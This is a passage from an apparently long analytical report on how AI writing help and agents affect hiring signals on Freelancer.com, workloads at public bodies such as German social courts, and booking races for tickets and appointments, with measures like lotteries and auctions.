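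The platform's records do not include workers' ability or costs, so Galdin and Silbert infer both from workers' bids and effort. The records show how the chance of winning a job varied with the bid and the effort. If workers know those chances, a bid of $150 and two minutes of effort make sense only for someone with a particular combination of cost and ability. From these estimates, the researchers can work out how much employers could learn from a letter and how much employers would pay for ability.

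The study estimates that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher. Reputation and the other visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, while the correlation between ability and the letter score was 0.55. More able workers also tended to have somewhat higher costs.

With writing free in the simulation, letters reveal nothing, so workers compete on their bids and employers fall back on reputation and other visible facts. Workers in the top fifth for ability get hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Costs matter as well, as the changes in the chance of being hired show:

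| | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

Workers with the highest ability and high costs lose the most because they can't prove their ability or undercut other bidders. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68. Workers' surplus, meaning how much better off they are for taking part, falls by 4%. Employers gain less than 1% because they hire less able workers but also pay them less. Total surplus falls by only 1%.

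In the job example earlier in this report, welfare fell by almost half when letters stopped being informative. That example had no bids, and a weaker worker cost as much to employ as a strong one. On Freelancer.com, lower prices compensate employers for most of the loss, and other freelancers get the work that abler ones lose. A regulator who looked only at total welfare would see hardly any harm, even though a skilled freelancer could lose a fifth or more of her jobs.

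These are all simulated results. The simulation removes all the information in letters, whereas real letters kept some value. It also holds the number of applications fixed, so the 1% excludes any harm from extra applications. The model leaves out the future value of building a reputation, which probably explains its estimate that over a quarter of workers would pay to be hired. Actual winning bids fell by 4.6% after ChatGPT, close to the simulated figure, but the average of all bids fell almost as much, so the loss of the signal may not be the reason. Galdin and Silbert estimated ability only for the earlier period, so they cannot check whether the ablest workers actually lost jobs later.

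### What happened when the writing tool arrived

Cui and colleagues studied an AI cover-letter tool that Freelancer.com introduced on 19 April 2023. Members on its more expensive plans could click a button to generate a letter from the job advert and their profile. The platform had not announced the tool beforehand, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers followed 5.8 million applications to 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those in the advert.

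The study compared how letters changed among workers with and without the tool. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, while using it raised tailoring by 1.31. The effect of access was smaller because workers with access still wrote most of their letters without the tool. Workers submitted over three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute.

Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer starts with an applicant) weakened by 51.8%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than newer employers did.

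The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for people who had not used the tool, falling by 36% for their letters and 70% for the AI-assisted ones. Some of these people may have used ChatGPT instead, but the pattern is what a congestion externality in information would look like, in which workers who still write their own letters get less for the same effort because other people's letters have become easier to write.

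Employers relied more on work history, and the link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Similarly, Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued one standard deviation of reputation as much as a bid about $28 lower before ChatGPT and $46 lower in 2024. That shift favours established workers, but newcomers also made up a larger share of applicants. People who had never won a job on the platform sent 13% of applications in the earlier period and 21% in the later one, and their share of the applications that employers considered rose from 8% to 15%. Easier writing may have removed an obstacle to applying for some of them.

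Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to interviews, hires or completed work, or in bids or wages. This is consistent with a small total loss, although who gets hired can change while the totals stay the same. Their data end in September 2023, when employers could still learn something from letters and also had applicants' reviews. School-leavers applying for a first job have no such reviews, so the loss of informative letters could do more damage in their case.

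The two studies measure tailoring differently and reach similar conclusions, but both cover Freelancer.com, so their evidence comes from only one market.

### Why writing help can still get people hired

Other research finds that writing help benefits applicants. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), as cited by Cui and colleagues, found that software that mainly corrected spelling and grammar made workers more likely to be hired without making employers less satisfied. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the AI tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by 5.2%. That estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the assumption that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend. The assumption may not hold, because GPT-4 had come out only a month before the tool and the workers with access were much more active to begin with.

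These findings are compatible with a loss of information, because an experiment that gives a writing tool to only some applicants measures their advantage over the others. Suppose 100 equally good people apply for a job and the employer interviews ten. A researcher gives 50 of them the tool, and six of those get interviews, compared with four of the other 50. The tool appears to raise a person's chances by half. But if all 100 had it, the employer would still interview ten people, and each applicant would have the same one-in-ten chance as before anyone had the tool. To learn what happens when everyone uses it, researchers would have to vary access across whole groups of jobs that draw different applicants.

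Writing help can also benefit everyone if it removes something that misled employers. A good programmer with poor English may look careless until software fixes her spelling, and an employer who then hires her benefits too. This could be why employers in the study by Wiles and colleagues were no less satisfied. Correcting spelling also left much of the useful information intact, if those employers were like the ones on Freelancer.com, who paid far more for tailoring than for polish. But a tool that also does the tailoring removes the difference between applications that employers relied on.

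AI help narrows the gaps between applicants in both cases. On Freelancer.com, the AI tool improved cover letters more for people who had previously tailored them poorly than for skilled writers. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) cites a similar finding from Abbas Nejad and colleagues (2026) that cover letters improved most among lower-quality applicants. Whether this is fair depends on the job. It may remove an irrelevant handicap for a bricklayer, but it hides how well a press officer writes, which is a skill the employer is hiring for.

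### When a better letter just raises the bar

So far the harm has come from employers learning less, but Vaccari shows that AI help can be wasteful even when employers still learn everything. In his model, stronger and weaker applicants can demonstrate ability by producing something an employer can look at, such as a written application. Stronger applicants must produce enough that weaker ones don't find it worthwhile to imitate them.

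Suppose being recognised as strong is worth $100 to an applicant. Without AI, each unit of quality in the application costs a weaker applicant $10 of effort and a stronger one $5. To prove her ability, the stronger applicant has to spend $50 on ten units, because matching them would cost a weaker one the whole $100.

Now an AI tool produces a unit for $1 in computing, plus $1 of editing by a weaker applicant or 50 cents by a stronger one. Because the weaker applicant can imitate her for only $2 a unit, the stronger applicant must produce 50 units to distinguish herself. This costs her $75, at $1.50 a unit. The employer learns exactly what it did before, but she spends $25 more in effort and computing.

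In Vaccari's results, welfare can either fall or rise. It may rise if both groups send the same application and the employer stops trying to tell them apart, provided that the effort saved is worth more than the mistakes.

He also considers how sellers of AI tools choose whom to help. A seller can profit from giving weaker applicants better help, because this makes it easier for them to imitate stronger applicants, who then buy more help themselves. When several sellers offer the same technology, competition lowers the price to the cost of computing, and applications fully reveal ability. A single seller may prefer an offer that leads weaker applicants to buy help and become indistinguishable from stronger ones who work without AI.

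Employers in the model can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Stronger applicants would use this option first because they gain the most from it. In some cases, though, making room for more trials leads a single seller to switch from stronger customers to weaker ones, and the employer ends up with less information than before.

The model assumes that an applicant can always make the application more impressive. That assumption fits portfolios and sample projects better than cover letters, which soon reach a point where nobody can improve them. The model also treats ability as fixed and assumes the application has no value of its own, so it would overstate the waste if preparing a sample project taught the applicant something useful.

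### Measures an employer can compute

An employer can measure both harms from its own records. It should compare the same kinds of job in the same months of different years, so that seasonal swings and changes in the mix of vacancies do not distort the result.

- **Volume.** Count applications per advert and per hire, and record the numbers of adverts and hires separately. Also count how many different people applied and how many applications each sent. This distinguishes wider interest from the same people applying for everything.
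- **Attention.** Calculate the share of applications that a member of staff opened, and the staff hours spent on each hire. Time to fill is a poor substitute, because it can stay the same while staff ignore more applications.
- **Suitable applicants.** Draw perhaps 100 applications at random from each period, remove the dates and have the same people judge which meet the job's requirements. If 40% of 50 applicants used to qualify and 30% of 100 do now, the share has fallen but the employer has 30 suitable people instead of 20.
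- **Information in the letter.** Score letters from both periods with the same questions, then compare interview rates for the best and worst third. If these were 12% and 4% before and are 9% and 7% now, staff rely on letters much less. To find out whether they are right to, interview a few applicants chosen at random without showing the interviewers the letters, and check whether the letter scores predict the interview results.
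- **Quality of hires.** Follow everyone hired in a given quarter and record how many are still employed, and performing well, after three months and after a year. Use the same group throughout. The Employ figures in HR Dive put the share of new hires still employed after three months at 84.6% in 2025 but first-year turnover at only 12.1%, which cannot both be true of the same people.

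## Measuring the load on service lines, public offices and inboxes

A court, benefits office or complaints body usually has to deal with everything it receives, whereas an employer with too many applications can leave some unread. Extra submissions to a public office therefore lengthen waits, and the increase depends mostly on how busy the office already was.

### Why a few more cases can mean much longer waits

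Suppose an office can finish 100 cases a day on average and cases arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

The wait is 0.05 days with 80 arrivals a day, 0.2 days with 95 and a full day with 99. Going from 95 to 99 adds about 4% to the work but makes the wait five times as long. The office still has spare time on average, but it can't use idle time in the morning to handle cases that arrive in the afternoon. The less spare time it has, the longer it takes to clear each bunch of cases.

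Most of the extra delay falls on people other than the sender. In this model, one more case adds arrivals/(capacity − arrivals)² days of waiting, summed over everybody else:

| Arrivals per day | Average time for one case | Waiting that one more case adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 0.2 days |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 3.8 days |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 days |

Longer submissions also increase delays, even when the number of submissions stays the same. If 95 cases arrive each day and the average case takes 4% more work, the office can finish only about 96 cases a day instead of 100, and the average time rises from 0.2 to 0.87 days. If arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing. With 105 arrivals a day and a capacity of 100, the office would be 1,250 cases behind after 250 working days.

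When urgent cases go first, the whole delay can fall on other people. Suppose 10 of the 95 daily cases are emergencies and staff drop everything else to handle them. If four more emergencies arrive each day, an emergency still takes about 0.01 days, but the average time for an ordinary case rises from 0.22 to 1.16 days.

Real offices have several staff, who can work overtime, and some people give up waiting, but waits still climb steeply as demand nears capacity. An office therefore needs to know its spare capacity as well as how much its demand has grown.

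### A search for surges in twelve countries

The broadest evidence on public services comes from 84 surges in demand that Schmitz and colleagues collected. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, across 13 areas of government such as benefits, courts and tax. A service counted only if AI could plausibly have made submitting easier, demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation, and the public body or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. The 84 cases that passed came from 11 of the countries, and a human reviewer checked each one.

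Services received more requests in 60% of these 84 cases, longer or more complex requests in 90%, and both in half. In 87%, the load increased because a language model made legal-sounding text easy to produce. Nineteen cases involved courts and legal services, 10 involved complaints to regulators, and nine involved benefits.

The percentages describe only the cases collected. The researchers looked only for surges and had no comparison group of similar services that AI had not affected. Only 25 cases had yearly volume figures, and some of those started rising before ChatGPT came out. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials to make the same mistake independently. But the officials' judgments may not be independent, since they can read the same news stories and all notice the same long, fluent letters. The study is evidence that AI-related surges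 are probably happening in many places, but it can't show how common they are or how much of any surge AI caused.

#### Which services are most exposed

The worst-hit services had two traits in common. First, a successful submission was worth a lot to the person making it or obliged officials to do substantial work. Second, the difficulty of applying had protected the service, which had few limits on the length or number of submissions. Objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and civil claims in Britain and South Korea fit this description.

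Schmitz and colleagues turn this into a risk matrix with 13 factors. Five concern the likelihood of a surge: what agents can do, how many people can use them, how well they work with the service's forms and website, how much effort a submission takes and what the sender can gain. The other eight concern severity and cover how efficiently and flexibly the office works, whether the law fixes entitlements or requires individual answers, whether the budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply, and what each successful submission costs. A tax return takes a lot of effort and can bring a refund, which raises the risk, but each person can file only one a year, which limits the extra volume. Information requests usually have no such limit, and officials often have to search for documents to answer them.

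The matrix is useful as a checklist, but nobody has yet tested whether it predicts surges. Schmitz and colleagues based it mainly on theory and past surges and did not score their own 84 cases with it.

Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, often with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In 17%, they added friction, as when Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses. In 25%, they introduced their own AI tools, including one in Brazil that detects fake medical certificates. The researchers describe the impact so far as moderate. They did not measure whether the responses worked.

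### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes over benefits, pensions, disability and health insurance. Benefit claimants pay no court fee and don't need a lawyer. They can bring an ordinary claim or make an emergency application for a provisional ruling.

Schmitz and colleagues write that caseloads at some of these courts rose 55% in 2025. According to NRV (2026), a judges' association, that figure covers only emergency applications in North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026), the state's official series, reports a 9.3% rise in ordinary claims. Other courts show a similar contrast, as do national figures from a judges' magazine survey reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026).

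| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Ordinary claims | Emergency applications | All new cases | Cases open at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (survey) | +10% | +47% | – | – |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | +9% | +55% | – | +4% (claims only) |
| Duisburg | +10% | +53% | +13% | +4% |
| Detmold | – | – | +11% | −1% |
| Hesse | – | – | +19% | +2% |
| Saxony | – | – | +8% | – |

The rise has since accelerated. Hesse's courts received 46% more cases in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and emergency applications made up 23% of them, up from 15% in 2025, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026). *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites national figures from groups that support claimants. Emergency applications against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, rose 125% between January and July compared with the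 same months of 2025, and ordinary claims rose 19%.

These increases follow a long decline. Ordinary claims in North Rhine-Westphalia were still 15% lower in 2025 than in 2017. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) lists 728 emergency applications about basic income support in 2025, compared with 1,273 in 2016. The court also went from the equivalent of 31.3 full-time judges to 29.4 in a year, so new cases per judge rose 21% while new cases rose 13%. About a third of the increase per judge therefore came from the loss of staff.

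#### How much of the rise is due to AI

The Duisburg court says there are many signs that AI is a major cause of the jump in emergency applications that began in the second half of 2025. Many applicants had no lawyer, and judges regularly found invented laws and rulings in very long filings. But people don't label AI-written filings, and the estimates rest on judges' experience, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). The federal government told the Bundestag in 2026 that it had no concrete findings on whether such filings were increasing in Germany's other courts.

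Other causes are plausible. Hesse's higher social court also points to rising living costs and says that welfare reforms will bring further cases. One of the groups Sell cites says jobcentres have become harsher. The timing doesn't establish the cause, because people could use chatbots for free for more than two years before Hesse's numbers turned upwards in spring 2025.

In Hesse, cases about basic income support rose 42% in 2025, while those about accident insurance stayed flat. People on basic income support may have had more to dispute, or they may have used AI more because they couldn't find a lawyer. The parliamentary question that prompted the government's answer cites 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law.

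Courts could better judge whether AI is behind a rise in cases by comparing applicants with and without lawyers. If authorities had become harsher, both groups should bring more cases. A rise only among people without lawyers would point more strongly to AI, although harsher authorities could produce the same pattern if lawyers were already fully booked and couldn't take on many more cases.

#### What the rise has done to waiting times

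In an interview in Rath's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of the Federal Social Court warned that emergency cases could block the courts. The 2025 figures are less severe than that warning. Average case duration in Duisburg fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months. Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* reports a slightly smaller backlog despite 11% more new cases, because the court completed nearly 7% more. In Hesse, the duration of emergency cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 months while that of ordinary claims rose from 20 to 20.7 months, as one would expect when urgent cases come first.

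Average case duration is a poor early warning because it covers only cases that ended during the year, many of which began before the surge. A wave of quickly withdrawn claims can even lower it. The age of open cases is a better guide. If Hesse's courts kept receiving cases at the pace of early 2026 and completed as many as in 2025, their backlog would grow by about 4,700 cases a year, or 18%.

Case counts also leave out the extra reading. Emergency applications now often run to 20 pages or more, and Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions filings of up to 300 pages in Saxony. Judges have to read them and check the references. When judges in Hesse ask questions about a filing, they often get another long AI-written text that answers incompletely and contains new false references. A court could measure this extra work by having judges record their hours on a small random sample of cases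 each quarter.

#### Where the dispute stands

Hesse's higher social court argues that free access to the social courts gives people no reason to hold back a hopeless claim. It notes that other German courts charge fees and give legal aid to people who can't pay. Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee before the state justice ministers met in November 2026, and a welfare association objected, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026). The ministers called for measures against AI-written emergency applications, and taz reported on 20 November that a fee was possible. Two days later, Schebitz (2026) wrote in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* that the ministers were still examining a contribution from applicants.

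NRV suggests giving people easy digital access and assistance when they make emergency applications and claims. That might shorten filings without turning anyone away, whereas a fee would reduce the number of filings but not the length of those that remain.

### Information requests, consultations and complaints

Australia's federal government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after officials cited a surge in AI-generated ones. Opposition and crossbench politicians attacked the proposal. Schmitz and colleagues list the fees among responses that "appear effective", but a fee still under consideration can't yet have reduced requests. They also classify this case, unusually, as involving more requests but not longer ones. A fee per request suits that problem better than it suits the German one, but it would also deter journalists and people seeking their own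 records.

British authorities can already refuse some requests by law. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* lists requests that exceed a cost limit and those that are vexatious or repeated. Under the regulator's guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how someone wrote it. That seems right, since a careful request drafted with AI takes no more work to answer than the same request drafted by hand.

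Public consultations can attract even larger surges. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that supporters of a go-kart track, with help from AI, sent the City of Sydney 3,682 submissions about its lease. The previous record for a development application was 800. The track's operator said the submissions totaled 345,000 words, or about 94 words each, and would take council staff 45 days to read. At 200 words a minute, one person could read them all in about 29 hours, so the 45-day estimate is plausible only if staff must also log and classify each submission. An office estimating its load should time reading, logging and classifying separately, because software may be able to do some of this work.

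Complaints bodies also report increases, but there is little evidence of how much AI contributed. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, recorded a 40% rise in cases between 2023–24 and 2024–25 and named generative AI as one factor, according to RadicalxChange. Berlin's data protection authority received 8,436 submissions in the first eleven months of 2025, and heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority* reports that chatbots helped drive the increase. Of these submissions, 2,644 were formal complaints and 5,772 were requests for advice, such as how to have data deleted. The two kinds need to be counted separately because a routine question may take minutes to answer, while investigating a company can take months.

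The evidence is thinner still for ombudsmen and similar services that settle consumer disputes. The German news agency dpa reports in *Antragsflut* (2026) that dispute-resolution bodies are seeing more cases, probably in part because consumers use AI.

### Company support, sales messages and bug reports

Public evidence on company support lines consists mostly of forecasts. In 2023, the research firm Gartner predicted that automated "machine customers" would account for 20% of customer-service contacts by 2026. Few companies could check this against their own records, because a web form filled in by an agent leaves much the same record as one filled in by a customer. A company can still measure contacts per 1,000 orders, repeat contacts about the same order, and staff minutes per contact. A rise in contacts per order that faulty products or late deliveries can't explain would be consistent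 with customers using agents to complain.

The email security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI had written about half of the spam it detected in April 2025. This doesn't show that recipients had more spam to sort, because AI may have merely replaced the old templates. AI-voiced telephone calls are harder to count than emails because an unanswered call leaves no text or recording to classify.

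Specialists who serve other professionals can also be overloaded. RadicalxChange reports that requests to the office that drafts bills for the US House of Representatives rose 72% in the first sixty days of the current Congress. The office's lawyers said that repairing AI-drafted text took them longer than writing it from scratch would have. The increase in requests could have political causes, but the lawyers' complaint is about the time each request takes, which AI affects directly.

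Software maintainers have some of the clearest figures, because they eventually find out whether a reported flaw is real. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who found security flaws in the tool. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026 after a wave of poor AI-written reports. By his account, more than 15% of reports in earlier years described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. That means maintainers had to investigate at least twenty reports to find one flaw, up from six or seven.

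AI may not explain the whole fall, because people had already reported many of curl's easier flaws. The 2025 rate may also be a poor guide to later reports, since AI systems have become much better at finding real flaws. If most reports are correct, maintainers could still have more than they can fix, but deterring the reports would leave users exposed to those flaws.

### Testing whether the new demand is unmet need

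Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital argues in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that bad service design often holds back demand for public services that the law would allow. He asked an agent whether the council tax band for his house was fair. It reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and offered to take the matter further. He stopped it there, but estimates that an appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p. He expects much of the new demand to be legitimate and some of it fraudulent. He also cites a rise of over 60% in British benefit appeals since 2022, but that figure alone can't show whether the additional appeals deserved to succeed.

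Comparing success rates before and after the rise, as suggested earlier, gives better evidence, although the overall rate can mislead because it mixes old and new demand. Suppose a complaints body used to receive 100 complaints a month and uphold 40, and now receives 150:

| Upheld now | Overall success rate | Additional complaints upheld | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 20 of 50 | The paperwork was keeping out grievances as sound as the rest |
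| 50 | 33% | 10 of 50 | The new complaints are weaker, but some people now get a remedy they would have missed |
| 40 | 27% | None | The extra work has produced no extra remedies |
| 30 | 20% | Ten fewer in total | Overloaded reviewers may be rejecting sound complaints |

If monthly complaints rise from 100 to 150 and the number upheld rises from 40 to 50, ten more people get a remedy each month. The share upheld falls from 40% to 33%, which could be mistaken for evidence of junk complaints. If reviewing a complaint costs $100, the 50 extra reviews cost $5,000, or $500 for each additional remedy. That is a low price for restoring somebody's rent but a high one for refunding a parking ticket.

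Saxony has published figures for a rough version of this test. Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit* reports that new social court cases rose 8.2% in 2025. Claimants won 21.22% of the ordinary claims that judges decided, down from 23.35%. If those rates applied to every new case, claimants would have won slightly fewer cases in total despite bringing more.

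That conclusion would be premature. The success rate had already fallen from 26.34% in 2022, before new cases began to rise. Ordinary claims often take more than a year, so many decisions in 2025 concerned claims from before the surge. The rate also leaves out 1,403 claims that the authority conceded and 576 that were settled. If authorities concede strong cases early, judges are left with the weaker ones.

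A change in the mix of cases can also lower the success rate. In Duisburg, claimants fully or partly succeeded in 33.4% of all ordinary claims but in only 17.2% of those about basic income support. If basic income support claims rose from 30% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would fall by about two percentage points, even if claims of every type were as strong as before. Saxony's rate fell by as much in 2025, and basic income support was one of the areas where its courts received more cases. Courts therefore need to compare success rates within each type of dispute.

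The case for unmet need is stronger at the jobcentres. People lodged about half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025, according to the groups Sell cites. Between a quarter and a third of completed objections led to a full or partial correction, as did about a third of completed court claims. Official errors or omissions accounted for 51% of the successful objections. With so many wrong decisions, some people who never objected were probably entitled to more money. Nationwide, there were 182,099 fewer new social court cases in 2024 than in 2010, a fall that the social welfare association VdK (2026) blames on declining trust in the justice system. The fall is only weak evidence for that explanation, because it could also mean that people had fewer problems.

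Objections to jobcentres rose 31% in the first seven months of 2026. If the share that succeed holds steady, the paperwork had been keeping people from challenging the jobcentres' mistakes, and making fewer mistakes would reduce the load without deterring anyone from objecting.

Courts would get the quickest answer from emergency applications, which judges decide within weeks. In Hesse, applicants won fully or partly in 16% of the emergency cases decided in 2025. Publishing that rate every quarter, separately for people with and without lawyers, would show whether it falls as applications multiply. Rereading a sample matters here too, because judges can miss a sound claim among pages of invented case law.

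## Repairing the race for tickets, tables and appointments

An overloaded complaints office can still answer everyone eventually, but a restaurant with 100 tables cannot seat 2,000 parties. Most booking pages give each place to whoever asks first, so speed decides who gets in.

Speed matters only when places run out, and they run out quickly when they are free or cost less than people would pay. If a ticket costs $50 and plenty of people would pay $200, arriving a second before the next buyer is worth up to $150. The seller may have kept the price low out of kindness to fans, but the low price also rewards the fastest buyers.

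Suppose 2,000 people want the 100 tables that a restaurant releases online. If 100 of those people have agents that check the page every second and the rest check by hand, the 100 with agents get every table. The other 1,900 then have good reason to get agents too. Once everyone has an equally fast agent, each person has a 5% chance, the same as if the restaurant had drawn names at random. But the agents now send 2,000 requests a second, or 7.2 million an hour, while a draw would need only 2,000 entries.

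The diners may also waste money on speed. Suppose a table is worth $50 to each of them. If only one diner buys a faster agent, that diner's chance of getting a table rises from 5% to near certainty, a gain worth about $47.50. If all 2,000 pay $2.50 for the same extra speed, everyone still has a 5% chance, and together they have spent $5,000, the full value of the 100 tables.

### How resellers hold places for strangers

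Checking names at the door does not stop resale if the booking page reopens cancelled slots immediately. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes how resellers get round the check. Their software monitors the page and books slots as soon as they appear, using invented names. When a customer pays, the software cancels one of these bookings and immediately rebooks the slot in the customer's name, so the customer's identification matches the booking. Slots that the reseller neither sells nor cancels go unused.

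Resellers charged up to $500 for free appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Resellers in China sold appointments at prestigious hospitals for up to 50 times the official price. The German Foreign Office tried delaying the return of cancelled slots, adding slots, handing the service to private firms and giving out some slots by email, but resellers stayed active. Delaying the return of cancelled slots does little because software can keep checking for them longer than any person can.

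An ordinary person's agent may send exactly the same requests as a reseller's bot, but the agent is booking one place for somebody who intends to use it, while the bot collects places for resale. A booking site can hardly distinguish the two by looking at a single request, but it can use the activity around the request, such as many accounts paying with one card or somebody cancelling and remaking bookings within seconds.

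Getting rid of resellers would still leave a race. The 2,000 agents in the restaurant example belong to people who simply want dinner.

### Drawing lots instead of racing

Hakimov and colleagues propose that an office collect requests for a fixed period, such as a day, and then draw lots for the free slots. A reseller can still win slots under invented names but can't transfer them to customers, because cancelled slots go into the next draw, where anyone might win them.

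Collecting requests for a draw and checking names stop resellers only when used together. If speed decided who got a slot, a reseller could take orders in advance and book in customers' real names. If the office drew lots without checking names, a reseller could send thousands of entries, win nearly every slot and sell them all. With both measures, a customer's entry has the same chance whether she sends it herself or pays someone to send it, so she has no reason to pay.

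The researchers tested this at the Technical University of Berlin with 240 participants in 40 groups. Each group had one reseller and five people seeking appointments, with four slots available in each round. In half of the rounds, two seekers sat out, so there were enough slots for everyone. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to a seeker, and only that seeker knew the exact value. The reseller could pay 150 points to enter the market and set a price. In the race, the reseller always got to the slots first, and in the draw, the reseller could submit up to ten million entries.

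With five seekers, theory predicts that the reseller will enter the race, book everything and charge 60 points, which a seeker will pay four times in five. It sells 3.67 slots on average, takes in 220 points and keeps 70 after costs. Under the draw it should stay out. The last five rounds of each condition went roughly that way:

| | Race, five seekers | Draw, five seekers | Race, three seekers | Draw, three seekers |
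|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resellers who entered | 79% | 20.5% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Average profit per reseller | 23 | −23 | −20 | −10 |
| Average gain per seeker | 30 | 55 | 55 | 74 |

Resellers earned less than predicted in the race, partly because about a quarter of the seekers who would have gained from buying refused to, perhaps to punish the reseller. Each group played the race, then the draw, then both again, and resellers returned when the race resumed, so it is unlikely that they had stayed out of the draw just because they had lost interest.

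Most of the seekers' gains in the draw came from resellers spending less effort on getting between people and a free service. With five seekers, the filled slots were worth about the same under both systems, roughly 290 points a round in the race and 285 in the draw. After subtracting what resellers spent on entering, about 170 points remained in the race and 250 in the draw. The researchers chose the 150-point cost themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how large this saving would be at a real office.

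It also leaves out much of what makes real booking systems difficult. Nobody had to wait for the result of a draw or lose ten draws in a row, and no seeker could enter twice.

Cheap AI agents could also weaken the result. In the draw with five seekers, 41% of the resellers who entered submitted at least ten entries, enough to crowd out most other people. Flooding the draw earned them nothing directly, but Hakimov and colleagues show that a reseller could in theory threaten to do this to make a seeker pay. On average only one seeker pays, so the threat is worthwhile only if a single sale covers the reseller's costs. In the experiment it never could, because entering cost 150 points and the highest possible price was 85. A reselling operation run by agents might cost very little, so a real draw would depend heavily on checks that allow one entry per person.

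A draw also records everyone who lost, so the office can see how many more slots it needs. A full calendar doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether 101 or 2,000 people wanted the 100 slots.

### Urgent needs and duplicate entries

People usually object to a lottery because it gives someone whose visa expires next week the same chance as someone planning a holiday. A race also ignores urgency, but a public office may not want to defend either system. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra lottery tickets to people with urgent needs or long waits.

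Giving urgent applicants extra tickets in a draw still leaves most of them without a place when places are very scarce. Suppose 2,000 people enter a draw for 100 slots, and the 100 with urgent cases get five tickets each. Their chance of a slot rises from 5% to about 19%, while everyone else's falls to about 4%, so roughly 80 urgent applicants get nothing. If missing out would do them serious harm, the office should set slots aside for them and draw lots for the rest. It would then need evidence of urgency that an agent can't write, such as a travel date or a doctor's letter, because otherwise nearly every applicant will soon claim urgency.

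Extra tickets are better suited to helping people who keep losing. In a daily draw with a 5% chance of winning, about one person in 22 would still be waiting after 60 draws. Adding a ticket for each failed attempt would make such long waits rarer.

Duplicate entries are a more serious threat. If one of the 2,000 diners enters under 20 email addresses, her chance of getting a table rises from 5% to about 64%. If everyone copies her, the restaurant has 40,000 entries and each person's chance is back to 5%. Diners are then competing to submit the most entries, although this still produces far less traffic than checking every second.

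Honest people can also cause trouble by entering many different draws. Suppose ten restaurants each hold a separate draw for 100 tables on the same evening, and the same 2,000 people have their agents enter all ten. About 800 people win at least one table, but 1,000 tables are on offer, so about 200 go to people who already have one. The restaurants then face cancellations or empty tables, while about 1,200 people have no table.

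A joint draw avoids this. Each person submits one ranked list, the system puts everyone in random order, and each person in turn gets the highest choice still available. Hakimov and colleagues suggest the same method for appointment times. It works well for one public office with several branches, but competing restaurants would have to share a booking system, and diners' agents might still rank the same few tables first.

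### Selling places by auction

An auction removes the advantage of being fast by letting the price rise until only as many buyers remain as there are places. Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller, introduced auctions for some concert seats in 2003. In *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, Bhave and Budish (2017) compared the results with resale prices on eBay, using data from 576 concerts from 2007.

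Fans bid an amount per ticket, the highest bidders got the best seats, and winners paid what they had bid. Because Ticketmaster auctioned only some of the seats in each price category, the researchers knew what every auctioned ticket would have cost at the fixed price. They also looked for eBay sales of tickets in the same section and row for the same concert.

The average auction price was $274, and tickets resold for about $6 more, a difference that could be due to chance. At the fixed price, the same tickets would have cost $145 on average and resold for $136 more. Auctions therefore removed nearly all of the average resale profit and almost doubled what performers earned. The most experienced 1% of bidders still made about $19 a ticket, which Bhave and Budish think may be a reasonable return for their time and risk.

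These were mostly the best seats, where underpricing tends to be worst, so the results can't show what would happen if a performer auctioned every seat. Inexperienced bidders also occasionally paid far too much. Charging everyone in a row the same price, set by the highest winning bid for the row behind, would protect inexperienced bidders from the worst mistakes.

#### Who pays for the improvement

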